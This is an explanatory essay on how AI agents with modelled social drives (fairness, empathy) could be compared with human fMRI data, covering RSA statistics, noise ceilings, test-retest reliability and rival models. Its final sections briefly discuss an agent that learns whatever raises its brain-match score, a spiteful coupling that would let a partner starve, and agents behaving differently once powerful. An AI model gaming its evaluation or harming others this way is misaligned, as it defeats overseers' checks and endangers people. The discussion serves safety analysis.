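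Suppose there are four conditions: fair and unfair offers, each from a person or a computer. The agent's one signal is 0 for any fair offer, 3 for an unfair offer from a person and 1 for an unfair offer from a computer. The brain distances below are invented.

| Pair of conditions | Brain distance | Agent distance |
|---|---|---|
| Fair person, fair computer | 0.2 | 0 |
| Fair computer, unfair computer | 0.4 | 1 |
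| Fair person, unfair computer | 0.5 | 1 |
| Unfair person, unfair computer | 0.6 | 2 |
| Fair person, unfair person | 0.9 | 3 |
| Fair computer, unfair person | 1.0 | 3 |

Researchers usually compare the order of the distances rather than their sizes, because nobody knows exactly how neural activity translates into a scanner signal. Here, Spearman's rank correlation is 0.97. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) recommends using Kendall's tau-a instead when a model predicts ties, as this agent does. In the paper's simulation, Spearman's correlation scored two oversimplified models above the true one. Kendall's tau-a for this agent is 0.87.

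However, RSA doesn't show whether a signal goes up or down. If the agent's signal were −3 and −1 for the unfair offers instead of 3 and 1, every distance would stay the same. An agent that found unfair treatment rewarding would therefore get the same score as one that found it unpleasant. This is a serious gap in a test of social instincts, and the designer would have to check the direction separately.

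RSA also discards the location of activity within a region, summarizing the whole population instead. Nili and colleagues contrast this with regression, which can map which voxels follow which variables.

### Why four conditions are too few

A high correlation between two short tables can easily arise by chance. To check for this, researchers shuffle the condition labels in one table and recalculate the correlation. The p-value is the share of all possible labelings that give a correlation at least as high as the correct labeling does.

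Four conditions give only six pairwise differences and 24 possible labelings, so even if the correct labeling scores best, the p-value is 1/24, or about 0.04. A researcher who tests two brain regions and corrects for testing both cannot get a significant result. The agent above has a signal of 0 for both kinds of fair offer, so swapping those two labels changes nothing, and its lowest possible p-value is 2/24, or 0.08. For an agent that responded only to whether an offer was fair, the lowest possible p-value would be 8/24, or 0.33.

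The numbers grow quickly with more conditions. *Representational models* gives the number of differences between K conditions as K(K − 1)/2.

| Conditions | Pairwise differences | Labelings |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 24 |
| 6 | 15 | 720 |
| 7 | 21 | 5,040 |
| 20 | 190 | over 2 billion billion |
| 40 | 780 | far more |

Nili and colleagues say this test needs at least seven conditions, and their software requires 20.

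Scanning more people doesn't solve this. A researcher can calculate a separate correlation for each person and test whether the average is above zero, which can produce a tiny p-value even with four conditions, but the result applies only to those four conditions. In *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2021) simulated pairs of models that were equally good over 1,000 conditions and compared them on a smaller sample of those conditions. Tests that allowed only for differences between people wrongly indicated that one model was better up to 60% of the time. The error rate rose as they added people, because data from more people show more precisely which model happens to suit the chosen conditions.

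In other simulations by Schütt and colleagues, estimates of uncertainty became accurate with about 20 people and 40 conditions, which is a reasonable target for a social experiment. Researchers could create 40 conditions by combining five sizes of offer, human and computer proposers, high and low expectations, and offers to oneself or to a stranger (5 × 2 × 2 × 2). Each of these variations has already been used, though not all together. Ten repeats of each condition at 12 seconds per trial would take 80 minutes of scanning. Because all 40 conditions would be versions of one game, a good score would be little evidence of how the agent responds to exclusion or to a friend's pain.

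Social experiments vary widely in how many stimuli they use. *The Neural Representational Space of Social Memory* compared responses to 12 faces, which gives 66 pairwise differences. *Parallel processing of distinct facial signals*, an EEG study, used 900 stimuli, which gives 404,550. Faces can be shown quickly, but participants need time to decide on each offer, and an offer has less effect if they stop believing the proposer is real.

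### The noise ceiling

Even a perfect model can't correlate at 1 with noisy scans. The best score it could expect is the noise ceiling:

noise ceiling = √(reliability of the brain data × reliability of the agent's signal)

Reliability here means the correlation expected between a measurement and a repeat of it. An agent with no randomness, reset before each run, gives the same signal every time, so its reliability is 1. Researchers estimate the reliability of the brain data by splitting the trials in half and correlating the two halves. Each half is noisier than the full data, so a standard correction raises the correlation from *r* to 2*r* ÷ (1 + *r*).

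If the halves correlate at 0.25, the reliability of the full data is 0.5 ÷ 1.25 = 0.40, and the ceiling is √0.40, or about 0.63. An agent that scores 0.38 has reached 60% of the possible score. But this percentage depends on how accurate the reliability estimate is. If the true reliability were 0.20, the ceiling would be 0.45 and the same agent would have reached 85%.

In RSA, researchers often estimate the ceiling from differences between people instead. They average everyone's table and correlate each person's table with that average. This gives an upper bound because the average includes that person's own noise. Leaving the person out of the average gives a lower bound. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026), which compares AI models with brain responses to pictures, reports both. According to Nili and colleagues, a model below the ceiling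 needs improving. If a model reaches the ceiling but the ceiling is far below 1, they see a reason to improve the experiment.

### The NeuroAI Turing Test

A noise ceiling doesn't show how similar an agent has to be to a brain before it counts as brain-like. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) propose a standard in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*. Alan Turing's original test was whether a machine's behavior could pass for a person's. Their version adds that the machine's internal signals should differ from a person's no more than people's signals differ from each other.

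The researcher first chooses a measure of distance *M*, such as 1 minus a noise-corrected correlation. If Xᵢ is the data from person *i* and Xₐ is the data from the agent under the same conditions, there are two sets of distances:

- between people: M(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) for every pair of different people
- between the agent and people: M(Xₐ, Xᵢ) for every person

A statistical test then compares the two sets. Feather and colleagues suggest one that doesn't assume a distribution shape, such as the rank-sum test, which checks whether the values in one set tend to be larger. The agent's signals pass if the test finds no significant difference (p is at least α, commonly 0.05) and a summary such as the difference in means doesn't show the agent to be systematically further away. A model of a whole organism must also match human behavior, though researchers can test a model of a single brain area on its signals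 alone.

If two people's data, each with a reliability of 0.40, correlate at 0.24, the agent that scored 0.38 against one person's data with that reliability looks closer to the person than another person does. This is only because the agent's own signal has no noise. The ceiling for the two people is √(0.40 × 0.40) = 0.40, so their similarity after correcting for noise is 0.24 ÷ 0.40 = 0.60, the same as the agent's.

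By this standard, some models of vision are nearly good enough. Feather and colleagues report that models reach about 90% of the consistency between animals in part of the macaque visual cortex, and nearly 90% in the mouse visual cortex. Models of the rodent entorhinal cortex, an area involved in navigation, also come close. But in the dorsomedial frontal cortex of primates, the best models fall far short of the similarity between animals, and models of human hearing also fall clearly short. None of these examples involves a social reward, but the frontal result is the most relevant precedent because much of the evidence on unfairness and exclusion comes from the frontal lobe and the insula.

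#### Passing for lack of data

The weakest part of the definition is that the agent passes when the test finds no difference, which becomes more likely as the data get worse. Suppose there are only three people. Their distances from each other are 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40, and the agent's distances from them are 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90. The agent is on average more than twice as far from the people as they are from each other. But with three values in each set, a two-sided rank-sum test can't produce a p-value below 0.10, so any agent would pass this part of the test. The comparison of means should catch this failure, but the definition doesn't set a maximum allowed difference.

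Feather and colleagues accept that limited data can make the test too lenient, and regard this as a fault of the dataset. They recommend checking whether the similarity between brains keeps rising as researchers add neurons, stimuli or repeats, which would mean the dataset is still too small. A stricter rule would require the designer to choose an acceptable gap in advance, such as 10% of the similarity between people, and show with reasonable confidence that the agent is within it. An agent tested on poor data would then fail.

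The distances between people are also not independent. Twenty people make 190 pairs, and one person who moves their head a lot affects all 19 pairs that include them. An ordinary rank-sum test treats the 190 pairs as independent, so its p-value isn't reliable.

Large differences between people also lower the standard. In the Ultimatum Game, some people refuse almost every low offer and others accept them. Suppose half of the variation in each person's signal is common to everyone and the rest is individual. Two people's signals would then correlate at 0.5, while an agent that reproduced only the common half would correlate with each person at √0.5, or 0.71. Feather and colleagues expect some models to exceed the similarity between brains by resembling an average brain in this way. Such an agent could model what people share well but miss whatever makes one person refuse and another accept.

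### How repeatable are the human measurements?

Before fitting an agent to human scans, a designer should know whether the same people would give the same results if scanned again. Elliott, Knodt and colleagues (2020), in *What Is the Test-Retest Reliability of Common Task-Functional MRI Measures?*, collected 90 experiments that had scanned people more than once. They used the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is near 1 if people keep their positions relative to each other from one scan to the next and near 0 if they don't. The average was 0.397, conventionally rated "poor", in the 77 experiments that reported every ICC. The other 13 reported only ICCs above some cutoff, and these averaged 0.705, so selective reporting had made scans look much more reliable.

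Elliott and colleagues also analyzed repeat scans of 65 people doing 11 common tasks. The ICCs for the regions each task was meant to activate ranged from 0.067 to 0.485. *Investigating the neural substrates of Antagonistic Externalizing and social-cognitive Theory of Mind* gives the range for a task about social understanding as about 0.13 to 0.37 across regions. Deep regions were less reliable than the cortex, which adds to the difficulty of measuring the innate circuits in Byrnes's model. Duke Today (2020) notes that some of the scientists behind this analysis had done the most work in the field they were criticizing.

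These figures describe how reliably scans measure differences between people, and a group average can be reliable even when the figures are low. Suppose unfair offers raise three people's insula activity by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 in one scan and by 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0 in the next. The average increase is 1.0 both times, but the first scan doesn't predict who will have the largest response in the second. The finding that unfair offers activate the insula more than fair ones is based on a group average, so low ICCs do not undermine it.

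Low reliability undermines claims that people with stronger insula responses refuse more offers. If the brain measure has a reliability of 0.397 and the refusal rate 0.8, even a perfect relationship would appear as a correlation of only √(0.397 × 0.8), or 0.56. A true correlation of 0.3 would shrink to 0.17, and detecting it with the usual 80% probability would take about 270 people instead of 85. Few experiments on social instincts have had nearly that many. This is a reason to be cautious about building one version of an agent for each participant and requiring the versions to differ as the participants' brains do.

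#### Better measures

*fMRI can be highly reliable, but it depends on what you measure* replies to Elliott and colleagues that their small samples and single-region measures made fMRI look less reliable than it is. It cites brain patterns with ICCs above 0.75 from eight pain studies and a study of more than 300 people who viewed emotional images. It also notes that some uses of brain measures don't depend on individual differences.

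The felt-pain signature shows how much the amount of data matters. *Effect sizes and test-retest reliability of the fMRI-based neurologic pain signature* (Han, Ashar and colleagues, 2022) reports the following results.

| Time between measurements | Trials per person | ICC |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | about 70 on average | 0.84 |
| 5 days | 30 | 0.74 |
| 1 month | 5 | 0.46 |

The month-long study had both the longest gap and the fewest trials, so the table can't show how much each affected reliability. In the same-day data, though, reliability rose with the number of trials, and excellent reliability required at least 60. Sanfey's responders received only ten offers from people. A signature for unfairness may not need exactly as many trials as one for heat, but ten is unlikely to be enough.

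Han and colleagues also found that the signature tracked changes in one person's pain (effect size 1.45) much better than differences in pain between people (0.49). By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. This favors testing whether an agent's signal rises and falls from trial to trial as people's signals do.

Reliability is similarly mixed in reward tasks. *Behavioural and Neural Reliability of a Pavlovian‐to‐Instrumental Transfer Task* tested how learned cues influence people's actions. Brain measures from two halves of the same session agreed poorly in some regions and excellently in others, and agreement between sessions was lower. Behavior was only moderately stable, with an ICC of about 0.54 after three weeks, so behavioral targets need noise ceilings too.

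#### Seventy teams, one dataset

The result also depends on who analyzes the scans. Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, gave 70 teams the same scans of 108 people making risky decisions. Each team tested the same nine hypotheses, which were yes-or-no questions about activity in particular brain regions. No two teams analyzed the data in the same way, and their answers varied considerably, even among teams whose underlying brain maps were similar. Combining the maps from all the teams showed more agreement than the yes-or-no answers did, so much of the disagreement came from the threshold each team set for answering yes.

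Researchers have since tried to use this variation. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* develops ways to combine many analyses of one dataset into a single result, and tests them on maps from 55 of the 70 teams. In *HCP Multi-Pipeline*, Germani, Fromont and colleagues (2025) released the results of 24 typical analyses of scans from 1,080 people, though the scans cover only simple movements. A designer comparing two agents could likewise score both under a range of reasonable analyses. If the amount of smoothing changes which agent scores higher, the scans don't show which one matches the brain better.

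### Putting an agent in the scanner

The agent and the people have to face the same situation, which takes more than giving them the same offers. Sanfey's responders had met their partners and had spent their lives learning how people share money. An agent may receive only the number 2 and a label marking the proposer as human. If the designer supplies that label, part of the difference in the agent's responses to human and computer proposers comes from the input rather than from anything the agent worked out. Before the first trial, the agent also needs an expectation of what people usually offer, which the designer has to choose or train.

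The designer also has to choose which variable to compare. In Byrnes's model, candidates include the other person's apparent pleasure, the final reward, and the error in predicting that reward. Each could give a different score against the same brain region, and Byrnes is unsure where some of the components are. The designer should name the variable in advance, or choose it using some of the people and conditions and test it on others. Trying every variable and reporting the best, much as Feather and colleagues' formula takes the best-scoring layer of a neural network, can produce a high score by chance. If 100 unrelated variables each have 20 values, the strongest correlation with a brain region will typically be about 0.58.

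The agent's signals also have to be converted into simulated blood-flow signals. Schütt and colleagues did this with AlexNet, an image-recognition network, to check whether RSA could identify a known model. They treated one layer of the network as the "brain", averaged neighboring units to imitate voxels, blurred the result in time with a standard BOLD curve, and added noise. A wrong layer fit the simulated data significantly better than the right one in only 0.3% of simulations when both people and conditions varied. But they warn that errors would be more common with more similar models, and two agents that both refuse low offers may be much more alike than two layers of AlexNet.

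AlexNet's pictures had clear starting times, but many agents have no clock. An agent may process an offer in one step and refuse it in the next, so the designer must decide how many seconds each step represents. If the refusal comes two seconds after the offer, the BOLD responses to the two events mostly overlap, and the agent's signal for the offer can fit brain activity caused by the refusal. Varying the delay between offer and decision from trial to trial would help separate them. The designer must also decide how long each signal lasts, because longer neural activity produces a larger BOLD response. If the designer adjusts these timings to improve the fit, they become free parameters, and the agent must be scored on scans that were not used to choose them.

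## Would a match show that the agent works as people do?

Suppose an agent refuses unfair offers about as often as people do, and its internal signals resemble one person's brain activity as closely as another person's would. It is tempting to conclude that the agent works as people do. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, found this kind of inference in research that compares neural networks with brains. They wrote it out as a formal argument:

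1. If a model correlates with human behavior or brain data, it does what humans do.
2. This model correlates with the data.
3. Therefore, this model does what humans do.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but Guest and Martin suggest that nobody believes the first premise. Researchers believe the reverse, that a model which does what humans do will correlate with the data. The conclusion doesn't follow from that premise, just as wet grass doesn't prove that it rained.

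Guest and Martin compare the problem to two clocks with identical faces, one driven by clockwork and the other by a microchip. Opening one clock reveals nothing about how the other works. A brain scan shows more of the internal workings than a clock face does, but very different mechanisms could still produce the same scan.

They also point out that researchers apply the first premise selectively. If it were true, a model that clearly doesn't do what humans do couldn't correlate with the data. Yet an image-recognition network can mistake an obvious panda for a gibbon after someone alters the picture in ways people can't see. Researchers usually respond that the network needs different training, and still claim that it resembles the brain. Someone testing an agent with social drives could likewise count every match as support and blame every mismatch on noise.

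### When a match is evidence

A match can still be evidence that the agent works as people do, though not proof. It is stronger evidence when an agent that works differently would be less likely to match. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an agent has human-like drives, and that an agent with those drives would pass a test 80% of the time. If an agent without them would pass 60% of the time, a pass raises the probability of human-like drives to only 57%. If an agent without them would pass 5% of the time, a pass raises it to 94%.

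The designer therefore needs to know how rival agents would score, which usually means building some. Feather and colleagues, who proposed the NeuroAI Turing Test, accept that passing it can never prove a model correct and only means that the data haven't ruled the model out. They recommend testing models in more complex situations, where fewer wrong models are likely to pass.

### How easily different models pass

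Researchers have compared many networks with brain data on vision and language, and their results show that a high score can mean little. In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (2023), Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues dispute the common view that deep neural networks are the best models of human vision. In their response to critics, *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision* (2023), Bowers and colleagues say they object to judging networks mainly by how well they predict existing datasets, but not to using them. They want models that explain vision.

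Schrimpf and co-authors complain in a reply that Bowers and colleagues offer no alternative models and avoid public benchmarks. In *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis*, Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023) describe networks as a language for expressing hypotheses, so one network's failure doesn't count against all the others. That is a fair defense of networks in general, but it makes distinguishing between them more important.

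In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) found that brain scores, which measure how well a model matches brain activity, often can't show whether the model works as people do. They compared 47 vision models with brain scans of ten people who watched over 1,000 three-second videos. Models with very different designs and training scored about equally well in most visual areas. With regression, the best models predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did.

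Each visual area resembles some other areas more than others, and this profile was very similar from person to person. They therefore added a stricter requirement that a model component matching an area should have the same profile. Many top-scoring models failed this test, and models that had tied on the ordinary score differed sharply on it. A designer could likewise require an agent's "insula" to resemble the dACC about as much as the human insula does. A surprise signal might also pass this test, since both regions respond to surprise.

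In language research, some high scores came from trivial features. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi and Hadidi, 2024) examined datasets that earlier studies had randomly divided into training and test sets. Brain activity at one moment resembles activity a moment later, so a feature that encoded only closeness in time outperformed the language models. Without the random division, untrained language models still scored surprisingly well, but sentence length and position explained their scores. In the Ultimatum Game, trial number and offer size could also produce high scores. A designer should therefore score those two quantities on their own and hold out whole blocks of trials instead of single trials.

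Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, applied much stricter controls. The language model beat a simple baseline in 196 of 414 comparisons, but it never also beat the best of several deliberately spoiled alternatives, such as its own features shifted in time. This standard may be too strict, because the best of eight kinds of control can beat a good model by chance, although dropping any one kind did not produce an overall pass. Jia also checked whether real brain data could pass part of the test. In one dataset, recordings from one session passed as a model of another session on all nine measures. In a second dataset, recordings from one person failed as a model of another person on all nine, so a language model's failure on that dataset means little.

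Other results are more favorable. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) included networks of similar design trained on proteins instead of text, which is a useful check on whether language matters to the score. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025) found that models that predicted brain signals better also processed language in an order closer to the brain's (a correlation of 0.54). But both prediction and similarity of order improved with model size and context length, so they may not be independent evidence.

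A confound for one question can be a correct answer to another. Feather and colleagues discuss a claim that networks predict a visual area's responses largely from the backgrounds of pictures, and reply that the area does encode more than the object's category. Similarly, if the insula responds to surprise, a surprise signal that matches it is a good model of the insula but not of fairness.

### A rival that is only surprised

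Agents that learn by prediction usually compute something like surprise already, so a designer might match the insula's response without giving the agent any social drive. Suppose an agent expects half of a pot of 10, and its surprise signal is the distance between the offer and 5. For offers of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, the signal is 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the same values as the Fehr-Schmidt penalty for unequal splits with α at 0.5.

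Adding offers of 6, 7, 8 and 9 lowers the correlation between the two signals to 0.45, because surprise rises again while the penalty stays at zero. But the surprise-only agent would then match insula activity better than the agent with the penalty, because Xiang and colleagues found that this activity also rose when offers were unexpectedly generous.

The table compares three simple signals with findings from the human experiments.

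| Human finding | Surprise only | Unpleasantness only | Penalty for unequal splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insula responds more to unfair offers than fair ones | yes | yes | yes |
| Insula responds even if refusing can't punish the proposer | yes | yes | yes |
| Insula responds to unexpectedly generous offers | yes | no | no |
| dACC responds to violated expectations about acceptance | yes | no | no |
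| Left insula and cingulate have similar patterns for pain, disgust and unfairness | possibly | yes | no |
| Felt and observed pain have different whole-brain patterns | no | no | no |

Surprise alone can't explain why people refuse low offers and accept generous ones. But a designer could build an agent that has no social instinct and combines surprise with a learned concern for reputation. That agent would refuse low offers and reproduce much of the insula and cingulate data. Passing several of these tests wouldn't make the case that an agent works as people do much stronger, since an agent could pass most of them using the same surprise signal.

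### Instinct and upbringing

Nearly all the human data come from adults or teenagers, who have many years of social experience. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* treats even the concept of an insult as learned, so an agent could have the right innate circuit and still respond differently from people because it learned about a different world.

| | Human-like upbringing | Different upbringing |
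|---|---|---|
| **Human-like innate circuit** | likely to match | may fail |
| **No innate social drive** | may match | likely to fail |

An agent with Byrnes's circuit that grew up among partners who always offered 2 out of 10 might treat such an offer as friendly and show no sign of distress. An agent that valued only money but grew up with partners who rewarded fairness and punished greed could easily look more human than the first. Upbringing can matter this much because standards change quickly, as they did after only 30 offers in the experiment by Xiang and colleagues.

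One remedy is to raise every rival agent in the same simulated society, so that differences between them come from their innate parts. A designer can also score each agent before it learns anything. On Byrnes's account, a newborn Learning Subsystem has no concept of an unfair offer, so a good match at that stage would suggest a trivial cause, as it did for the untrained language models.

Neither check shows which human responses are innate. To investigate that, the designer could raise copies of the agent in societies with very different customs, note which signals appear in all of them, and look for the same signals in people from similarly different societies. But a response found in every society could still be learned, if every society teaches it.

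### Agents with social drives

Several researchers have built agents with something like social drives, but have compared them mostly with animal or human behavior rather than brain data.

Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, and Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, give agents a need to keep their own energy at a healthy level. In the simplest task, one agent has food and can eat it or pass it to a trapped partner. The agent's drive, which it learns to reduce, is

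D = D(self) + w × D(partner)

A hungry agent has a drive of about 3.00 and a fed one about 0.05. With *w* at 0.5, feeding a hungry partner therefore reduces the agent's own drive by about 1.47. Agents with this coupling learned to share, but agents that could see the partner's energy level without the coupling did not. In these simulations, knowing about another's need was therefore not enough to cause helping.

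The 2025 version also tests something close to Byrnes's reused predictor. Each agent has a fixed "facial expression" for every energy level. It learns to infer its own energy from its expression, then applies the same mapping to its partner's expression. In a larger environment, the best agents of this kind kept both partners alive for an average of 2,812 steps, compared with 1,182 when the part that reads expressions was random and untrained. Without coupling, pairs lasted about 350 steps. Some helping therefore appeared even when the agent couldn't read its partner properly, which is a good reason not to infer empathy from helping alone.

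Food sharing in capuchin monkeys inspired the task. Yoshida and Man did not compare the agents' drives or choices with measurements from people.

Other groups use spiking neural networks, whose units communicate in brief pulses as neurons do. *Brain-Inspired Affective Empathy Computational Model and Its Application on Altruistic Rescue Task* (Feng, Zeng and Lu, 2022) describes an agent that loses control of its movements when it hits a dangerous object and ends up somewhere it didn't predict. The model treats this prediction error as pain, and the agent turns red. Because the agent sees its own color while in pain, it learns to connect red with pain. Later, seeing another agent turn red activates its own pain units, and it learns to press a switch that rescues the other agent.

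This "pain" is close to the surprise-only signal. By the model's definition, an agent would also be in pain if someone unexpectedly pushed it toward safety. The signal is either on or off, so it couldn't reproduce the rise in people's ratings between 46 and 48°C. The rescue task comes from an experiment with rats, and Feng and colleagues did not test the signals against human recordings.

Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Emotional Empathy Mechanisms*, describe an agent whose shared distress suppresses a simulated dopamine signal. Relieving the other agent's distress restores the signal as a reward. The more strongly the agent's emotion units respond, the more often it interrupts its own task to help. Zhao and colleagues report that this is consistent with human research in which more empathic people gave more weight to others'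 interests.

The correlation between empathy and helping is the only direct comparison with people among these models, and it is a weak test. The designers set the empathy level by inhibiting the units that produce the reward for helping, so weaker inhibition was almost bound to produce more helping. A hard-coded bonus for helping, made larger for "more empathic" agents, would produce the same correlation. The model also follows the usual practice of assigning disgust to the insula and pain to the anterior cingulate, but these assignments are assumptions rather than results.

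*Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (2025) examines a small trained network and describes one unit as supporting "affective empathy" because the unit combines inputs that respond to the agent's own distress and to its partner's. Calling this empathy is much like inferring an emotion from an active brain region. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) is also a simulation study without human participants.

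### A stronger test

A more demanding test should compare several agents that behave alike. If one agent refuses more low offers than another, its signals may match the human data better simply because its choices do, so the designer should first adjust the agents until they refuse equally often. Training several copies of each agent from different random starting points would also help. Feather and colleagues argue that findings about a network's inner workings should hold across individuals, and a "fairness" signal that appears in only one copy out of ten may be an accident.

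Next, the designer should publish the predictions before anyone collects or analyzes the human data. The predictions should specify the agent's variable, the brain measure, the direction and rough size of the effect, and how long each step of the agent's processing lasts.

The experiment needs trials on which the agents' signals differ, such as unexpectedly generous offers or offers made to strangers. If two agents make the same predictions on every trial, scanning more people won't distinguish between them.

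After that, the agents should face a new task without further adjustment. An agent fitted to the Ultimatum Game might have to predict responses to Cyberball, or to a friend's pain. An agent that correctly models a social drive should be able to do this, but one that relied on some peculiarity of splitting money probably won't.

The last step is to intervene by removing the agent's counterpart of the insula. This should make the agent accept more low offers, as people with insula damage did in the larger of two lesion studies. If that component only registers surprise, removing it might instead slow the agent's adjustment to low offers, so it would keep refusing them. The designer should let the edited agent relearn for a while, because patients have usually had time to adapt.

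Interventions can also show whether the part of a model that matches the brain does anything useful. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) compared versions of GPT-2 that had kept their match with brain activity to versions that had lost much of it. Those that had kept it seemed better at grammar and meaning, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Jia removed candidate mechanisms from language models and recalculated their brain scores. Removal lowered the score in 2,710 of 4,320 cases, but none of these results passed all the controls.

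### Placebo pain relief as an example

People who felt less pain after a placebo also reported less empathy for another person's pain, at least in experiments from one laboratory. Three agents could explain this differently, even if all of them pay equally often to stop a friend's electric shocks:

- The *reuse* agent responds to a friend's pain with a component that learned from its own pain.
- The *separate* agent learned to help friends because others praised it for helping.
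- The *general* agent has a single signal for anything unpleasant.

Suppose each agent's signal is 6 for its own shock, 4 for a friend's shock and 5 for a bad smell. A local anesthetic halves the pain input from the agent's arm. A placebo halves the response of whichever component handles the agent's own pain.

| | Own shock | Friend's shock | Bad smell |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 6 | 4 | 5 |
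| Anesthetic, any agent | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Placebo, *reuse* agent | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Placebo, *separate* agent | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Placebo, *general* agent | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Placebo that makes shocks seem weaker, *separate* agent | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The published placebo result fits the *reuse* and *general* agents. It also fits the *separate* agent if taking the pill makes all shocks seem weaker, as the last row shows. The experimenter could rule out this last possibility by displaying the friend's own pain ratings and keeping them the same with and without the placebo. The *separate* agent's response to the friend should then stay at 4.

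The bad smell distinguishes the *reuse* agent from the *general* one only if the reused component is specific to pain. Byrnes's circuit uses a predictor of displeasure in general, so a placebo might weaken its response to the smell as well. An enemy's pain would be a better test. In the formula from Byrnes's model, if arousal is 1 and the other person's displeasure is −4, the reward is −4 for a friend and +4 for an enemy. A placebo that halves the perceived displeasure should change these to −2 and +2, reducing both sympathy and schadenfreude. The *general* agent would dislike seeing either person in pain, but less so after the placebo.

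Naltrexone blocked both placebo effects in people, so blocking the agent's counterpart of opioid release should restore its signals to 6 and 4. This result would be weaker evidence than confirming the predictions about the anesthetic and the enemy, because a designer who has read the naltrexone result can build it into the agent.

The human part of this test would need a fairly large sample. If the effects of placebo and anesthetic on empathy truly differed by 0.36 standard deviations, an experiment that gave everyone both treatments would need about 63 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

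### What passing would mean for safety

If an agent passed all these steps, its designer would have good reason to think that it shared part of the human mechanism, but that wouldn't make it safe. The abstract of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* traces compassion, friendship, spite and the sense of justice to the same innate reactions. The agent would even have to enjoy an enemy's suffering to pass the enemy test in the placebo example.

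The coupled agents built by Yoshida and Man have a similar weakness. They share food because *w* is positive. If *w* were −0.5, feeding a hungry partner would increase the agent's drive by 1.47 instead of reducing it, and the agent would have a reason to let the partner starve. Reading other people's feelings accurately would then make the agent more dangerous.

A designer could try to keep the compassion and remove the spite by never letting the friend-or-enemy parameter fall below zero. But the resulting agent would no longer match people when an enemy suffers, and human data couldn't show how the altered mechanism behaves as a whole. The change might also make the agent easy to exploit. If people refuse unfair offers partly because they want the proposer to lose money, an agent that can't have enemies might accept any offer.

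A compassionate agent can be exploited by fake distress. Zhao and colleagues tested their agent with a partner that sometimes faked distress. Without a defense, 63 of the agent's 187 acts of helping were responses to fake distress, and it often failed to finish its own task. Checking whether the partner was really in danger eliminated the problem, but they acknowledge that the deception was crude.

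If a designer rewards an agent for matching brain data, such as activity in the insula, the agent may learn whatever signal raises the score, and the score will no longer be an independent check. In reply to a similar worry, Feather and colleagues argue that researchers use many measures, and that brain scores have tended to level off or fall rather than rise steadily. This gives some reassurance about current benchmarks, but little about an agent trained directly on one small social dataset.

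### The case for testing behavior instead

Some readers may conclude that behavior across many situations is the better test. People affected by an agent care about what it does, and behavioral tests can include far more situations than scanning experiments can. If an agent behaves well in 3,000 randomly chosen situations, its designer can be about 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than one in 1,000 situations of that kind. A scanning experiment with 40 conditions can't support similar confidence.

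Behavior has also revealed differences that brain scores did not. Image-recognition networks matched brain activity well, but their strange mistakes on altered pictures showed how differently from people they could process images. Feather and colleagues themselves require a model of a whole organism to match human behavior, since any difference in behavior means that something inside differs too. Byrnes's standard for a good theory relies heavily on everyday behavior.

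The weak point is the phrase "of that kind", because the 3,000 situations can't show what the agent will do once it has more power than anyone had during testing, or when it first decides that someone is an enemy. Two agents with the same record could act very differently then, and knowing why each had behaved well would help predict which one would keep doing so.

Researchers may be able to learn why an agent behaves well without scanning human brains. They can read the agent's variables, edit them and rerun the same situation thousands of times, which they can't do with a person. For example, they can check directly whether its friend-or-enemy parameter can become negative. Human brain data have a narrower use, which is to help a designer choose between agents that behave alike when the designer wants to know which works more like a person.
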